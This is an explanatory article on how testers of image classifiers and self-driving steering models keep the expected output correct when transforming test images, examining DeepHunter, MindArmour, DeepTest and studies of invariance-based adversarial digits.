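# Label preservation when transforming test images for classifiers and driving models

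## Why a transformed image needs a known correct output

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. A driving model, in its simplest form, takes a frame from a car's front camera and returns a steering angle. Developers train both on examples instead of writing their rules by hand, then test them on separate images for which people have already supplied the right answers. No test set covers all the light, weather and camera angles that occur in use, so testers make new images from the ones they have. They brighten a photograph, rotate it, blur it, add artificial fog or alter a few pixels, then run the model again. If the answer changes, they report a failure.

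Counting a changed answer as a failure assumes that the old answer is still correct for the new image. Often it is, since a slightly brighter photograph of a cat still shows a cat. But if the photograph is brightened until it is completely white, a model that stops answering "cat" has made no mistake. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs the correct output for the new image, which nobody has recorded.

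### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's 1978 work. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting such a procedure. Sometimes a formal specification or an earlier version of the program provides one. Otherwise, a person has to judge each output, which is slow and expensive.

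*Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons why image classifiers are hard to test. A classifier accepts any image, so testers cannot list every case in advance. The expected output is often unknown or too expensive to obtain. And a single wrong answer does not prove a bug, because nobody expects the model to be right every time. Testers therefore usually count failures over many images, and that count is reliable only if the expected outputs are correct. The number of images to label also grows quickly. Applying ten kinds of change at five strengths each to a thousand photographs produces fifty thousand new images.

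### How metamorphic testing gets round it

In 1998, Chen, Cheung and Yiu's *Metamorphic Testing* proposed a way to test programs that does not need an oracle. The method builds new tests from the ones a program passes, which testers usually threw away as uninformative. One of the report's examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is very hard to check that a path is the shortest in a large network. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program returns 10 in one direction and 12 in the other, the tester knows that at least one answer is wrong, even without knowing the true distance.

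The report also gives the example of a system of linear equations. Swapping two equations must leave the solution unchanged, while swapping two columns of coefficients must produce the same numbers with two of them exchanged. So the method only required that the tester could predict how the output would change, if at all.

A later review, also titled *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), gives the definition now in general use. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of the function under test that links two or more inputs and their outputs. Image tests usually need only two inputs, the source image x, which is the original test image, and the follow-up image T(x), which a transformation T makes from it. If f is the model, the most common relation is f(T(x)) = f(x). *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues,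 2026) lists four steps in the procedure: choosing the source inputs, transforming them, running the system on all of them, and checking the relation. A reported failure is a test in which the model's outputs violate the relation.

In the 2018 review, a "necessary" property is one that can be deduced logically from the algorithm. The shortest-path relation is necessary in this sense because it follows from the definition of a two-way network. Some relations for image classifiers are too. Dwarakanath and colleagues reorder the pixels of every training and test image in the same way, retrain a support vector machine (a classifier that works from numerical comparisons between images), and require the same class and score for each test image. They can prove that this must hold because the reordering doesn't change the comparisons, so a violation points to a programming error.

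Testers have to judge from the pictures whether a cat in fog is still a cat, or whether a road calls for the same steering in the rain, because neither can be proved. The judgement may be right at one strength of the effect and wrong at another. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) describes a violated relation as indicating a strong likelihood of a fault, which is about right for programs whose relations are sound. For image transformations, the likelihood depends on how good the tester's judgement was.

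Testers still make that judgement mostly by assumption. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) deals with systems that search for similar pictures. There, a change that preserves the meaning of the query image takes the place of the oracle, and any result from a different category counts as a fault, with no human label. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, test classifiers under combinations of changes such as blur, brightness and zoom, which they describe as "expected to preserve their true label". Their robustness score is the share of transformed images on which the model still gives the original label:

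r = (1/n) · Σ 1[ f(T(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ]

Here n is the number of images, yᵢ is the label of the i-th source image, and the bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If the transformation turned one image in ten into a picture of something else, a model that classified every image correctly would score only 0.9, and the missing 0.1 would look like a weakness of the model.

### Label preservation, validity and realism

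A transformation preserves the label if the correct output is the same for the transformed image as for the source image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses O for an ideal labeller that gives every image its true class, or the symbol ⊥ if the image belongs to no class. For a transformation T and a source image x, label preservation means O(T(x)) = O(x). This notation helps to distinguish label preservation from two other properties that people confuse with it.

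Validity is a weaker condition than label preservation. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) counts an image as valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the task, or O(T(x)) ≠ ⊥ in the same notation. A photograph of a car is not valid for a classifier of animals. Extending the lower curve of a handwritten 5 until it closes into a loop produces a clean 6, which is a valid image for a digit classifier. But the change does not preserve the label, so a tester who still expects "5" has the wrong expected output. A filter that only checks whether an image looks like a digit would not reject this 6.

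An image can keep its correct label without looking realistic. A dog crudely recoloured in flat purple won't pass for a photograph of a real animal, but "dog" is still the right label. Riccio and Tonella use a digitally modified dog to make the same distinction. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) set out to generate test images that both look realistic and keep their true label. A tester looking for failures that will happen on real roads has good reason to discard purple dogs, but a model that misclassifies one has still made a real error, though perhaps an unimportant one.

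The correct output for a driving model is a steering angle, and no two drivers steer by exactly the same angle. Label preservation here can only mean that the correct angle stays about the same, so testers set a tolerance, which is how far the model's output may deviate before the test fails.

### How a change breaks the expected output

In the simplest case, a transformation turns one class into another, as when a 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9. The same problem arises in training, where people also transform labelled images and reuse the old labels. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) drops rotation for photographs of house numbers because it is "a wrong invariance for digits such as 6 and 9". Small changes can also alter the class. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change.

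Other changes destroy the information that the label depended on. DeepXplore, a program that generates test images, has a "light" operation that raises or lowers all the pixel values together, and Riccio and Tonella show that it left some digits almost completely white or black. Fog, blur and noise destroy the information gradually, usually with no exact strength at which the object disappears. As the strength increases, people first hesitate over the label, then disagree with one another, and then give up.

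A shift, a zoom or a crop can also move the object out of the frame. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) calls a transformation safe if it keeps the label, and notes that whether a shift is safe depends on its distance. The safe distance varies from image to image. Handwritten digits in the MNIST collection have unequal margins within their 28 by 28 pixel images, so a shift of three pixels may leave one digit intact and cut the edge off another. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) allows shifts of up to two pixels for this reason. A partly hidden object can be worse than a missing one, because it may look like something else. *Meta Pseudo Labels* gives the example of an 8 that looks something like a 3 when half of it is outside the picture.

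With driving models, a transformation can also change the correct action while leaving every object recognisable. Mirroring an image of a road that bends left makes the road bend right. Shifting the image sideways or tilting it makes it resemble the view from a car that is elsewhere in its lane or pointing in another direction, where a driver would steer differently. A person could confirm that each transformed image still shows a road, but that wouldn't help determine the correct steering angle.

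### False failures and false passes

If a test expects the output to stay the same and the model was right about the source image, the correct output and the model's output can each change or stay the same after the transformation.

| | Model's output stays the same | Model's output changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct output stays the same** | Pass, rightly | Failure, rightly |
| **Correct output changes** | False pass | False failure, if the model gives the new correct output |

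A false failure occurs when the model's output is correct but the test's expected output is wrong. A false pass occurs when the model keeps its old output and the test accepts it, although the correct output has changed. Suppose a transformation has turned a 5 into a 6, but the test still expects "5". If the model answers "6", the tester records a false failure, and if it answers "5", a false pass. If it answers "3", the model is wrong, but the test log lists the wrong expected output. An image with no correct label left, like the white rectangle, fits neither definition, and testers have to decide separately what to do with it.

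Papers often call a false failure a "false positive". *GenMorph* (2023) points out that the term is a little awkward here, because the standard definitions apply to one run of a program, whereas a metamorphic relation is checked across several runs together.

False failures at least leave a trace. They sit in the list of failures, where a person who opens the image can see what went wrong. False passes appear in no list, so no one goes looking for them. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has designed to fool a model, concentrated for years on small changes that alter the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues study the reverse, small changes that alter the true class while the model's answer stays put. For an image x with true label y they define

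ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

which is the size of the smallest change Δ that turns the image into a member of another class. Below that size no change can produce a false pass of this kind. Above it, a model that holds its answer against every change of the permitted size must get at least one image wrong, and a test that rewards a steady answer will reward the mistake.

Testers have to approximate ε*(x), because finding it exactly requires O, which they lack. A better way of measuring the change does not avoid this difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance which always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, since one could use it to label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

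### Four answers

The most common approach is to keep the change small by setting a parameter limit, the largest amount of a transformation that the tester allows, such as 30 degrees of rotation. Some researchers instead base the limit on human vision, measuring the human-tolerated range, the amounts of change at which people's answers do not measurably get worse. Testers can also keep the transformation and correct the expected output, replacing an invariance relation (same output) with an equivariance relation (output changed in a known way). For example, mirroring an image of a road should reverse the steering angle. Where human judgement is too slow or too expensive, testers can instead use an image-comparison metric, a number computed from two images that measures how similar they are.

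These approaches differ on whether an image that has lost information still has a correct output, for example whether a model should still follow a bend that fog has hidden. They also give different estimates of how many reported failures are false, partly because their labelling procedures differ, for instance in whether the people who check the images may answer "none of these". A limit established for one set of images may not hold for other images, other classes, or two changes applied at once.

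## Keeping changes small: fixed limits on image mutations

The simplest way to keep the original label correct is to change the image very little. A tester sets limits on brightness changes, rotation and noise in the test program once, and nobody has to inspect the images. The program produces the same result for the same image every time, so a team can rerun the tests after each model update, and another team can repeat them exactly.

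Not having to check labels by hand saves considerable time. In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues describe DeepHunter, which tests classifiers by fuzzing, or feeding software a stream of slightly altered inputs to find some that break it. They gave it 500 handwritten digits that a small network called LeNet-4 classified correctly. In 2,000 rounds of about 0.24 seconds each, or eight minutes in total, DeepHunter found up to 2,096 images on which the network changed its answer. A person checking those images for five seconds each would need almost three hours, and a careful study would ask several people.

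A limit can also be safe even though testers cannot find the exact size of the smallest change that would spoil an image's label. Any limit below that size will do, and a cautious tester can leave a wide margin. If every pixel in a photograph is one level brighter on the usual scale of 0 to 255, for example, there is no need to ask a panel of judges whether the label still holds. But changes this small seldom expose a failure, so testers want larger ones.

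### What the early generators restrict

Two early test generators for neural networks, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, limit image changes in different ways. Both search for changes that cause model errors and raise neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that the tests have activated. Besides the "light" operation, Riccio and Tonella describe two others in DeepXplore. "Occlusion" puts a small patch of random pixels in a predefined position, and "blackout" raises the pixel values inside random squares.

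These operations restrict the kind of change more than its size. The "light" operation cannot draw a new stroke on a digit, but a strong setting can wash the digit out. An occlusion patch is harmless in an empty corner but may cover the feature that distinguishes an 8 from a 3. DeepXplore has some protection against such label changes because it runs several models on the same image and looks for disagreement. If two models give different answers and the image still has a single correct label, at least one model is wrong, even if the label has changed. The original label is needed only to determine which one.

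DLFuzz adds noise to images and limits its size. According to *HOMRS* (Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh, 2021), DLFuzz relies on a distance metric to keep its images valid. The metric measures how far the new image is from the old one.

Some generators set hardly any limit. The operators in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) add noise, blur the image or set random pixels to arbitrary values. The program then clips pixel values to 0–255 "so that the resulted images are still valid images". Clipping guarantees a valid image file, but not that a person could label the picture. The program looks for images on which a compressed model behaves differently from the original, so a label that no longer fits does less harm than it would in a test of a single model.

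### How DeepHunter limits a change

DeepHunter limits both the kind and the size of the changes it makes to an image. Four of its eight transformations alter pixel values: contrast, brightness, blur and noise. The other four are affine transformations, which move the contents of the image but keep straight lines straight: translation, scaling, shearing (slanting) and rotation.

DeepHunter needs an elaborate rule because its changes can accumulate. It picks an image from a queue, transforms it and runs the model on the result. If the model's answer changes, DeepHunter reports a failure. If the answer stays the same and the new image activates parts of the network that earlier tests had not reached, the image joins the queue and may be transformed again. After several rounds, an image can combine blur, noise and extra contrast, even though each change may have looked harmless on its own.

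DeepHunter therefore allows at most one affine transformation in such a chain, but it allows repeated pixel-value changes. Xie and colleagues set this limit because, in their experience, repeated affine transformations tended to produce invalid images.

DeepHunter limits pixel-value changes using two measures of the difference between images. L0 is the number of pixels that differ, and L∞ is the largest change in any single pixel. If three pixels change by 10, 40 and 200 levels, L0 is 3 and L∞ is 200.

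Both measures become unreliable when a mutation moves the picture. Shifting a digit sideways by two pixels can change pixels along every edge by the full range, though anyone would read it as the same digit. For this reason, *HDTest* (2021), a study of fuzzing for classifiers that encode images as very long vectors, treats distances as meaningless for shifts. DeepHunter avoids the problem by measuring pixel changes against a reference image. This is the source image until the chain includes an affine transformation. After a rotation, for example, it is the rotated source image. The rotation itself is not measured, so only the parameter limit guards against a rotation that changes the label.

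Let s be the reference image, s′ the new image and size(s) the number of pixels. The rule is then

L∞(s, s′) ≤ 255, if L0(s, s′) < α · size(s)

L∞(s, s′) ≤ β · 255, otherwise

where α and β are fractions that the tester chooses. Since no pixel can change by more than 255 levels, the upper line sets no limit on the amount. If only a few pixels differ, they may change completely, and if many differ, each may change only slightly. The assumption is that neither a few stray pixels nor a faint change across the whole picture can alter what it shows.

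Huawei (2019) built a version of this rule into MindArmour, a software library for testing the security of AI models, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.2. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and 2% of that is 15.68, so a mutation may change up to 15 pixels by any amount, including from black to white. If it changes 16 or more, no pixel may change by more than 51 levels.

Fifteen pixels are a tiny part of the image, but the strokes of an MNIST digit are often only two or three pixels thick. A bar seven pixels long and two thick uses 14. In the right place, it can close the lower curve of a 5 to make a 6, or add the top of a 7 to a 1. The rule still allows the change, and the test keeps the old label. The rule also allows fifteen white pixels scattered over the background, which would look like dust, because L0 counts the changed pixels without regard to their position.

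The number of pixels a mutation may change also grows with the size of the image. In a 224 by 224 photograph, 2% is 1,003 pixels, enough to fill a 31 by 31 square. If the label depends on a small object, such as a distant bird, that square can hide it completely.

As evidence that the limits work, *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that its mutations keep the meaning of the original image with "up to a 98% validity ratio". The abstract in the conference programme gives the figure as 98%, without the "up to" that makes it a best case. Neither abstract says whether people or an automatic check judged validity, so the figure is hard to compare with results from studies that asked people.

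Even if 98% of DeepHunter's images do keep their label, the share of reported failures that are wrong could be much higher than 2%. Suppose DeepHunter makes 10,000 follow-up images, 200 of them have lost their label, and the model changes its answer on 500. A good model is likely to change its answer on the images that now show something else. If the 500 include all 200, then 40% of the reported failures are based on a wrong expected output.

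An implementation can also get a fixed rule wrong. In release 1.5 of MindArmour, Huawei describes the rule correctly in a comment, but the code below it does the reverse. When more than 2% of the pixels change, the code accepts changes of any size, and when fewer change, it requires each change to be below 51 levels. It would therefore accept a digit painted over in solid white but reject one with a single speck 60 levels brighter. The code also compares each new image with its immediate parent in the chain instead of a reference image, so a series of permitted steps can add up to a large change. Swapping the two conditions would not be enough to fix the check, because without a reference image most shifts and rotations would then fail it. MindArmour returns the source labels to the tester as "ground truth labels of mutated samples", whatever the samples look like.

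### Small changes that people read as a new digit

Researchers on adversarial examples have made images much like the 5 with the extra bar and shown them to people. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for invariance-based adversarial examples in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, as did Tramèr and colleagues (2020) in a fuller version of the same study. These examples are false passes made deliberately within a distance limit of the original image.

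The search program starts from a digit, say an 8, and rotates, shifts, slants and resizes the training images of all the other digits to find the closest match, perhaps a 3 that lies almost exactly over the 8. The pixels where the two differ strongly fall into a few clusters. Some clusters matter, such as those that open the loops of the 8, while others only reflect a slightly longer tail. The program tries combinations of clusters and uses a generative model, a network trained to produce digits, to score how much each result looks like a 3. This step halves the number of changed pixels on average.

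The program for the L∞ limit is simpler. It moves the value of each pixel in the source image towards its value in the matching digit, by at most ε. The researchers used ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. One researcher also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limits.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who judged the image agreed on a label other than the original. All the judges agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. So confusion about ordinary handwriting cannot explain the results for the altered images, which Tramèr and colleagues report as follows.

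| How the researchers made the images | Limit on the change | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Search program | Few pixels (L0) | 55% |
| Search program | ε = 0.3 for every pixel | 21% |
| By hand | ε = 0.3 for every pixel | 26% |
| Search program | ε = 0.4 for every pixel | 37% |
| By hand | ε = 0.4 for every pixel | 88% |

The L0 figure is probably too high for the 70% rule. The text of the 2020 paper lists 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, a total of 107 when there were only 100 images. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48, 34 and 18, which total 100. For ε = 0.3, they count 14 images with an agreed new label and 74 with an agreed old one, although their table also has 21%. The higher percentages seem to come from a looser rule that takes the most common answer. Under the 70% rule, about half the L0 images and a seventh of the images at ε = 0.3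 had clearly become another digit.

The successful L0 images differed from their originals in 25.9 pixels on average, more than the 15 that DeepHunter's rule permits with α = 0.02, so the study does not show that 15 is too many. But 15 may still be unsafe, because the researchers did not try to optimise the search, and we can infer little from an average about the digits that are easiest to alter.

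### Why a model that ignores small changes can be wrong

These images are a particular problem for models trained to withstand adversarial examples. In that training, developers alter each image in the way that most increases the model's error, up to a limit ε, and keep the original label. The model learns to give the same answer for every image within that distance of the original. If one of those images belongs to another class, the model learns to ignore the difference between the classes.

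Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white, whichever is nearer. It resists most changes smaller than half the range, because the rounding removes them. But if someone uses medium grey to add the strokes that turn a 1 into a 4, a person sees a 4, while the rounding restores the original 1. Even more simply, a model that gives the same answer to every image would pass every test that expects the output to stay the same.

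Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the fault. The digits in MNIST are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so two digits of different classes rarely lie close together. All the models in the study, whether or not they were trained to resist changes, classified 99% of the unaltered digits correctly.

The clearest result concerns a model with a mathematical guarantee. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proved that their model gives the correct test label to at least 87% of the MNIST test images under every change up to ε = 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their 100 program-made images at that limit. It gave the original label to 96 of them, so a test that expects the output to stay the same would record 96 passes. Its label matched the one people gave on only 63 of the 100 images, so at least 33 of those passes were false. On the images altered by hand, its labels matched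 people's 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it covers only the original labels, which no longer fit many of the changed images.

An ordinarily trained network did better on such images. Of those at ε = 0.3 that people had relabelled, it gave the new label to 33%, while a model trained to resist changes of that size gave it to none. This comparison is a little shaky because the ordinarily trained network tested by Jacobsen and colleagues also scored 0%. The trend across training limits is better evidence. Tramèr and colleagues trained models with ε rising from 0 to 0.4, and the larger the limit, the less often the model agreed with people on the altered digits. Even models trained with limits below 0.1 agreed with people less often than a model without such training. Ranking these models by how steadily they kept their answers would roughly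 reverse their ranking by agreement with people.

### Smaller limits for each task

There is good reason to think that the limit of 0.4 was simply too large. When the researchers lowered it to 0.3, the success rate of the images made by hand fell from 88% to 26%. DeepHunter's rule with β = 0.2 is even stricter for changes that affect many pixels.

The altered digits also came from a deliberate search for changes that would give them a new class, whereas ordinary blur or noise seldom adds a stroke. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch that are equal in size under L2, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that is nearly invisible. Their study proves that a change within a distance limit can alter the label, but not that a test generator will often produce such a change.

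The study itself relied on fixed limits. Its search was based on the assumption that a training digit keeps its label when rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. The researchers had people check the results and dropped the images that had not kept their labels, so generous limits were good enough for their purpose.

Test generators such as DeepXplore and DLFuzz search for changes that alter the model's answer, rather than changing images purely at random. The search will find plenty of harmless changes that make a poor model fail, but the easiest way to change a very good model's answer may be to change what the picture shows. The share of false failures can therefore rise as the model improves, even if the limit stays the same.

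A limit that is small enough for one task may be too large for another. Tramèr and colleagues cite work on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, in which changes of 25 levels out of 255 per pixel reliably fooled human labellers. In another study, changes of 32 levels could blend one class into another. The value β = 0.2 allows changes of 51 levels, which is less than the smallest ε in the human study on digits but well above the size at which designed changes can mislead people on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter on both digits and CIFAR-10.

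One limit may not even suit a whole dataset. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others, and they doubt that a single distance would work for all of MNIST. If a tester sets the limit for the closest pair, it will be needlessly tight for the rest, and the tester will miss real failures just beyond it. In the goldfinch example, a limit low enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes the harmless noise, so the tester would miss a real fault in a model that misreads the noisy bird.

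Tambon and colleagues object that a distance threshold applies to one image at a time and cannot show whether a transformation is safe in general. Their program, HOMRS, starts with transformations whose parameters have fixed ranges, then searches for combinations that do not make the tested model too uncertain. This removes images that look like noise to the model. Low uncertainty is a poor guide to the correct label, though, because a model can classify a 5 as a 3 with high confidence.

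Someone therefore has to look at altered images from the task and find where the labels begin to change. Fixed limits were meant to avoid this kind of manual work, but a tester can do it once and reuse the limit in later tests on the same kind of image.

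## Driving models: small changes plus a tolerance on steering

The steering angle treated as correct in a driving dataset is the one a particular driver was using when the camera took the frame, and drivers make small corrections even on a straight road. Udacity, an online school, released such recordings for a competition in 2016, and many later studies test the models that entrants built. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) treat angles of more than three degrees in the test recording as real bends and smaller ones as the driver's natural fluctuation.

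Testers limit how much the image changes and allow some tolerance on the steering angle, because nearly every model would fail on nearly every frame if the angle had to stay exactly the same. A tighter tolerance catches more real errors but also produces more false failures.

### How DeepTest changes a frame

DeepTest, a program by Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), has nine image transformations. It keeps the changes small and allows a tolerance on steering. The researchers tried it on three of the leading models from Udacity's competition. Epoch takes one frame at a time as input, Chauffeur takes the last 100 frames, and Rambo takes the differences between three consecutive frames.

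| Transformation | Range |
|---|---|
| Translation (shift) | 10 to 100 pixels, both sideways and down |
| Scaling | 1.5 to 6 times |
| Horizontal shearing (slant) | factor of 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Rotation | 3 to 30 degrees |
| Contrast | pixel values multiplied by 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Brightness | 10 to 100 levels added |
| Blur | four kinds of filter, most covering 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels |
| Fog and rain | Photoshop effects, with no range listed |

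Some of these changes are large. In a frame 640 pixels wide and 480 high, a shear factor of 1.0 slides the bottom row about 480 pixels sideways relative to the top row and pushes much of the nearby road out of the picture. Multiplying the contrast by 3.0 turns every pixel value of 85 or more into 255, the maximum. A shift of 100 pixels may require a different steering angle. Tian and colleagues first used the ranges on 1,000 frames to see which units of the networks each change activated, so the correct angle did not have to stay the same.

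Scaling is a weaker transformation than the table suggests, at least for Chauffeur. The researchers' released code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, enlarges the whole frame without cropping it, and Chauffeur's input routine then shrinks every frame to 320 by 240 pixels. Chauffeur therefore receives almost the original picture, which may be why DeepTest reports no scaling failures for it.

DeepTest can also chain changes together. Starting from 100 frames, its search applies random transformations, keeps each image that activates new units, and then transforms that image again. In the released code for Chauffeur, one step can rotate the image by up to 30 degrees either way or shift it by up to 50 pixels. Unlike DeepHunter, DeepTest doesn't limit each chain to one such geometric change.

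### A tolerance based on the model's own error

DeepTest accepts the model's output on a follow-up image if

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human driver's angle for the source image and θₜᵢ is the model's angle for the follow-up image. MSE is the model's mean squared error on unaltered frames, the average squared difference between its angles and the driver's. The tester chooses λ.

The rule compares the model's output with the driver's steering, not with the model's own output on the source image, so errors the model already made before the transformation also count. With λ = 1, even an unaltered frame would fail if its squared error was above the model's average. A less accurate model has a larger MSE, so the rule allows it larger errors, which makes it risky to rank models by their number of failures.

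The number of failures that Tian and colleagues report across all three models depends heavily on the choice of λ. For simple transformations, it also depends on a filter, ε, which they set to 0.03 here.

| λ | Simple transformations | Fog | Rain | Chains found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

The models and transformations are the same in every row. A tester could therefore report either 23,391 failures from simple changes or three, depending on whether they wanted to show that driving models are fragile or robust.

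Tian and colleagues chose λ = 5, which gives 6,339 failures, including 4,448 in fog and 741 in rain. Their running text swaps the fog and rain counts, but both of their tables and the sums of the counts for individual models support the figures given here. Rambo's failures in fog account for 4,112 of the total, or 65%. Rambo works from differences between frames, so an effect that varies from one frame to the next might disturb it more than steady fog would, though Tian and colleagues did not test this.

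### What λ = 5 means in degrees

Tian and colleagues report errors of 0.06 for Chauffeur, 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. These are almost certainly root mean squared errors, the square roots of the quantity in the formula, although the paper calls them mean squared errors. In ARiSE-Lab's scripts for Epoch and Rambo, the function that calculates the error takes the square root, and the next line prints the result under the name "mse". Ul Haq and colleagues also list Udacity's own score for Chauffeur, 0.058, as a root mean squared error.

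If Chauffeur's 0.06 is a root mean squared error, its mean squared error is 0.06², or 0.0036. Five times that is 0.018, so the tolerance was √0.018, or 0.134, which is 3.4 degrees. But if the researchers took the label "mse" literally and put 0.06 straight into the formula, the tolerance was √(5 × 0.06), or 13.7 degrees.

| Model | Printed error | Tolerance if DeepTest squared the figure first | Tolerance if it used the figure as printed |
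|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 2.8° | 12.5° |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 3.4° | 13.7° |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 5.6° | 17.7° |

The smaller tolerance for Chauffeur seems sensible because it is close to the three degrees that separate a driver's fluctuations from a real bend. With the larger one, a model could drive straight on at a bend that needed ten degrees of steering and still pass. The filter is supposed to keep only transformations that leave the model's mean squared error close to normal, but an ε of 0.03 would let them raise a true error of 0.0036 to about nine times its size. So Tian and colleagues probably chose ε with the printed figures in mind, and they may have used the same figures in the tolerance, which would make it the larger one.

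Even the conversion to degrees is uncertain. Ul Haq and colleagues adopt the 25-degree scale from DeepTest and say they could not find the unit documented anywhere else. ARiSE-Lab's code takes the labels from a field called "steering_wheel_angle" in the car's steering reports. A field with the same name in ROS's *SteeringReport*, a related message format for robots and vehicles, holds the steering wheel's angle in radians. If the labels follow the same convention, 0.134 is 7.7 degrees at the steering wheel. A steering wheel typically turns about fifteen times as far as the front wheels, so the front wheels would be off by only about half a degree.

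### A filter that can hide the worst failures

Tian and colleagues knew that some of their changes alter the correct angle. After a rotation of 30 degrees, they write, it is hard to define the correct behaviour automatically without knowing what the image contains. They therefore count failures only for settings, such as a rotation of 6 degrees, that satisfy

|MSE(T) − MSE| ≤ ε

where MSE(T) is the model's mean squared error on all the frames transformed in that way, still measured against the driver's original angles. If the average error hardly moves, DeepTest assumes that the correct angle has hardly moved either.

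A model's error also rises when the correct angle stays the same but the model steers badly on the transformed image, so DeepTest's filter can remove the transformations that the model handles worst. Suppose a slight blur makes a model steer 20 degrees wrong, or 0.8 on DeepTest's scale, on one frame in ten. The mean squared error rises by about 0.064, so with ε = 0.03 DeepTest discards that blur setting and reports none of the failures. If the model makes the same mistake on only one frame in twenty-five, the error rises by about 0.026 and DeepTest reports all of them.

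The filter can also keep transformations that it should remove. If shifting the road requires a new steering angle but the model's output barely changes, its error against the old angles stays low. The filter then keeps the shift, and the test records false passes.

This makes the results for simple transformations hard to interpret. DeepTest reports no rotation failures for Chauffeur or Rambo, and 13 for Epoch. Chauffeur and Rambo may have handled rotation well, or they may have handled it so badly that the filter removed every rotation setting. The failure count also depends on ε, rising from 95 at ε = 0.01 to 641 at ε = 0.05 when λ = 5.

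Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to fog or rain because the correct output should stay the same. They also did not apply it to chains of changes, because it cannot isolate one transformation in a chain. These three groups account for 95% of the failures at λ = 5. Fog would not have passed the filter for Epoch. In a separate experiment, Epoch's error was 0.10 on the original frames, 0.13 with rain and 0.18 with fog. The increase of 0.08 for fog is larger than any value of ε they tried, while rain's increase of 0.03 would have only just passed.

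Some evidence suggests that the fog left enough of the road visible. When the researchers retrained Epoch on some of the altered frames, with the old angles as labels, its error on other foggy frames fell from 0.18 to 0.10, the same as its original error on clear ones. The error could hardly have fallen that far if the fog had hidden the road. But the researchers split the frames of one recording at random, so many test frames probably had near-identical neighbours in the training set, and Epoch may have partly memorised the route.

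The case for keeping the original label is weaker when changes are chained. The search produced 1,339 images for the three models. If the 820 failures come from those images, the models failed on 61% of them, and Rambo on 77%. Because the search stacked several rotations and shifts without a filter, some of those images may have needed a different steering angle from the one in the label.

### How the researchers checked the failures

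Tian and colleagues looked through the 6,339 failures and judged that the model's output was actually safe in 130 of them (2%), a rate they describe as low. They call the check subjective and approximate, but say that all the authors reviewed the images and agreed on the result.

The average of 2% is low largely because of fog. DeepTest judged 8% of failures false for simple transformations, 6% for chains, 3% for rain and under 1% for fog. Without fog, the overall rate would be 5%. For Rambo in the rain, it was 41% (11 of 27 failures). A team that used DeepTest on a different mix of changes could easily get a much higher rate than 2%.

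Steering angles are probably also hardest to judge by eye in fog, because the road is partly hidden. The very low share might mean that Rambo's answers in fog were wildly wrong. It might also mean that the authors took the angle from the clear frame as correct, in which case their check relied on the assumption it was meant to test. They were also checking their own program, and an outside panel might have been stricter.

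### More realistic weather

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, object that DeepTest's simulated weather is unrealistic. Its fog looks like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and does not thicken with distance as real fog does. Its rain is lines drawn over a sharp picture, whereas real rain wets the camera or windscreen and blurs the view. When a model fails on such an image, they argue, it is hard to tell whether the model or the test is at fault.

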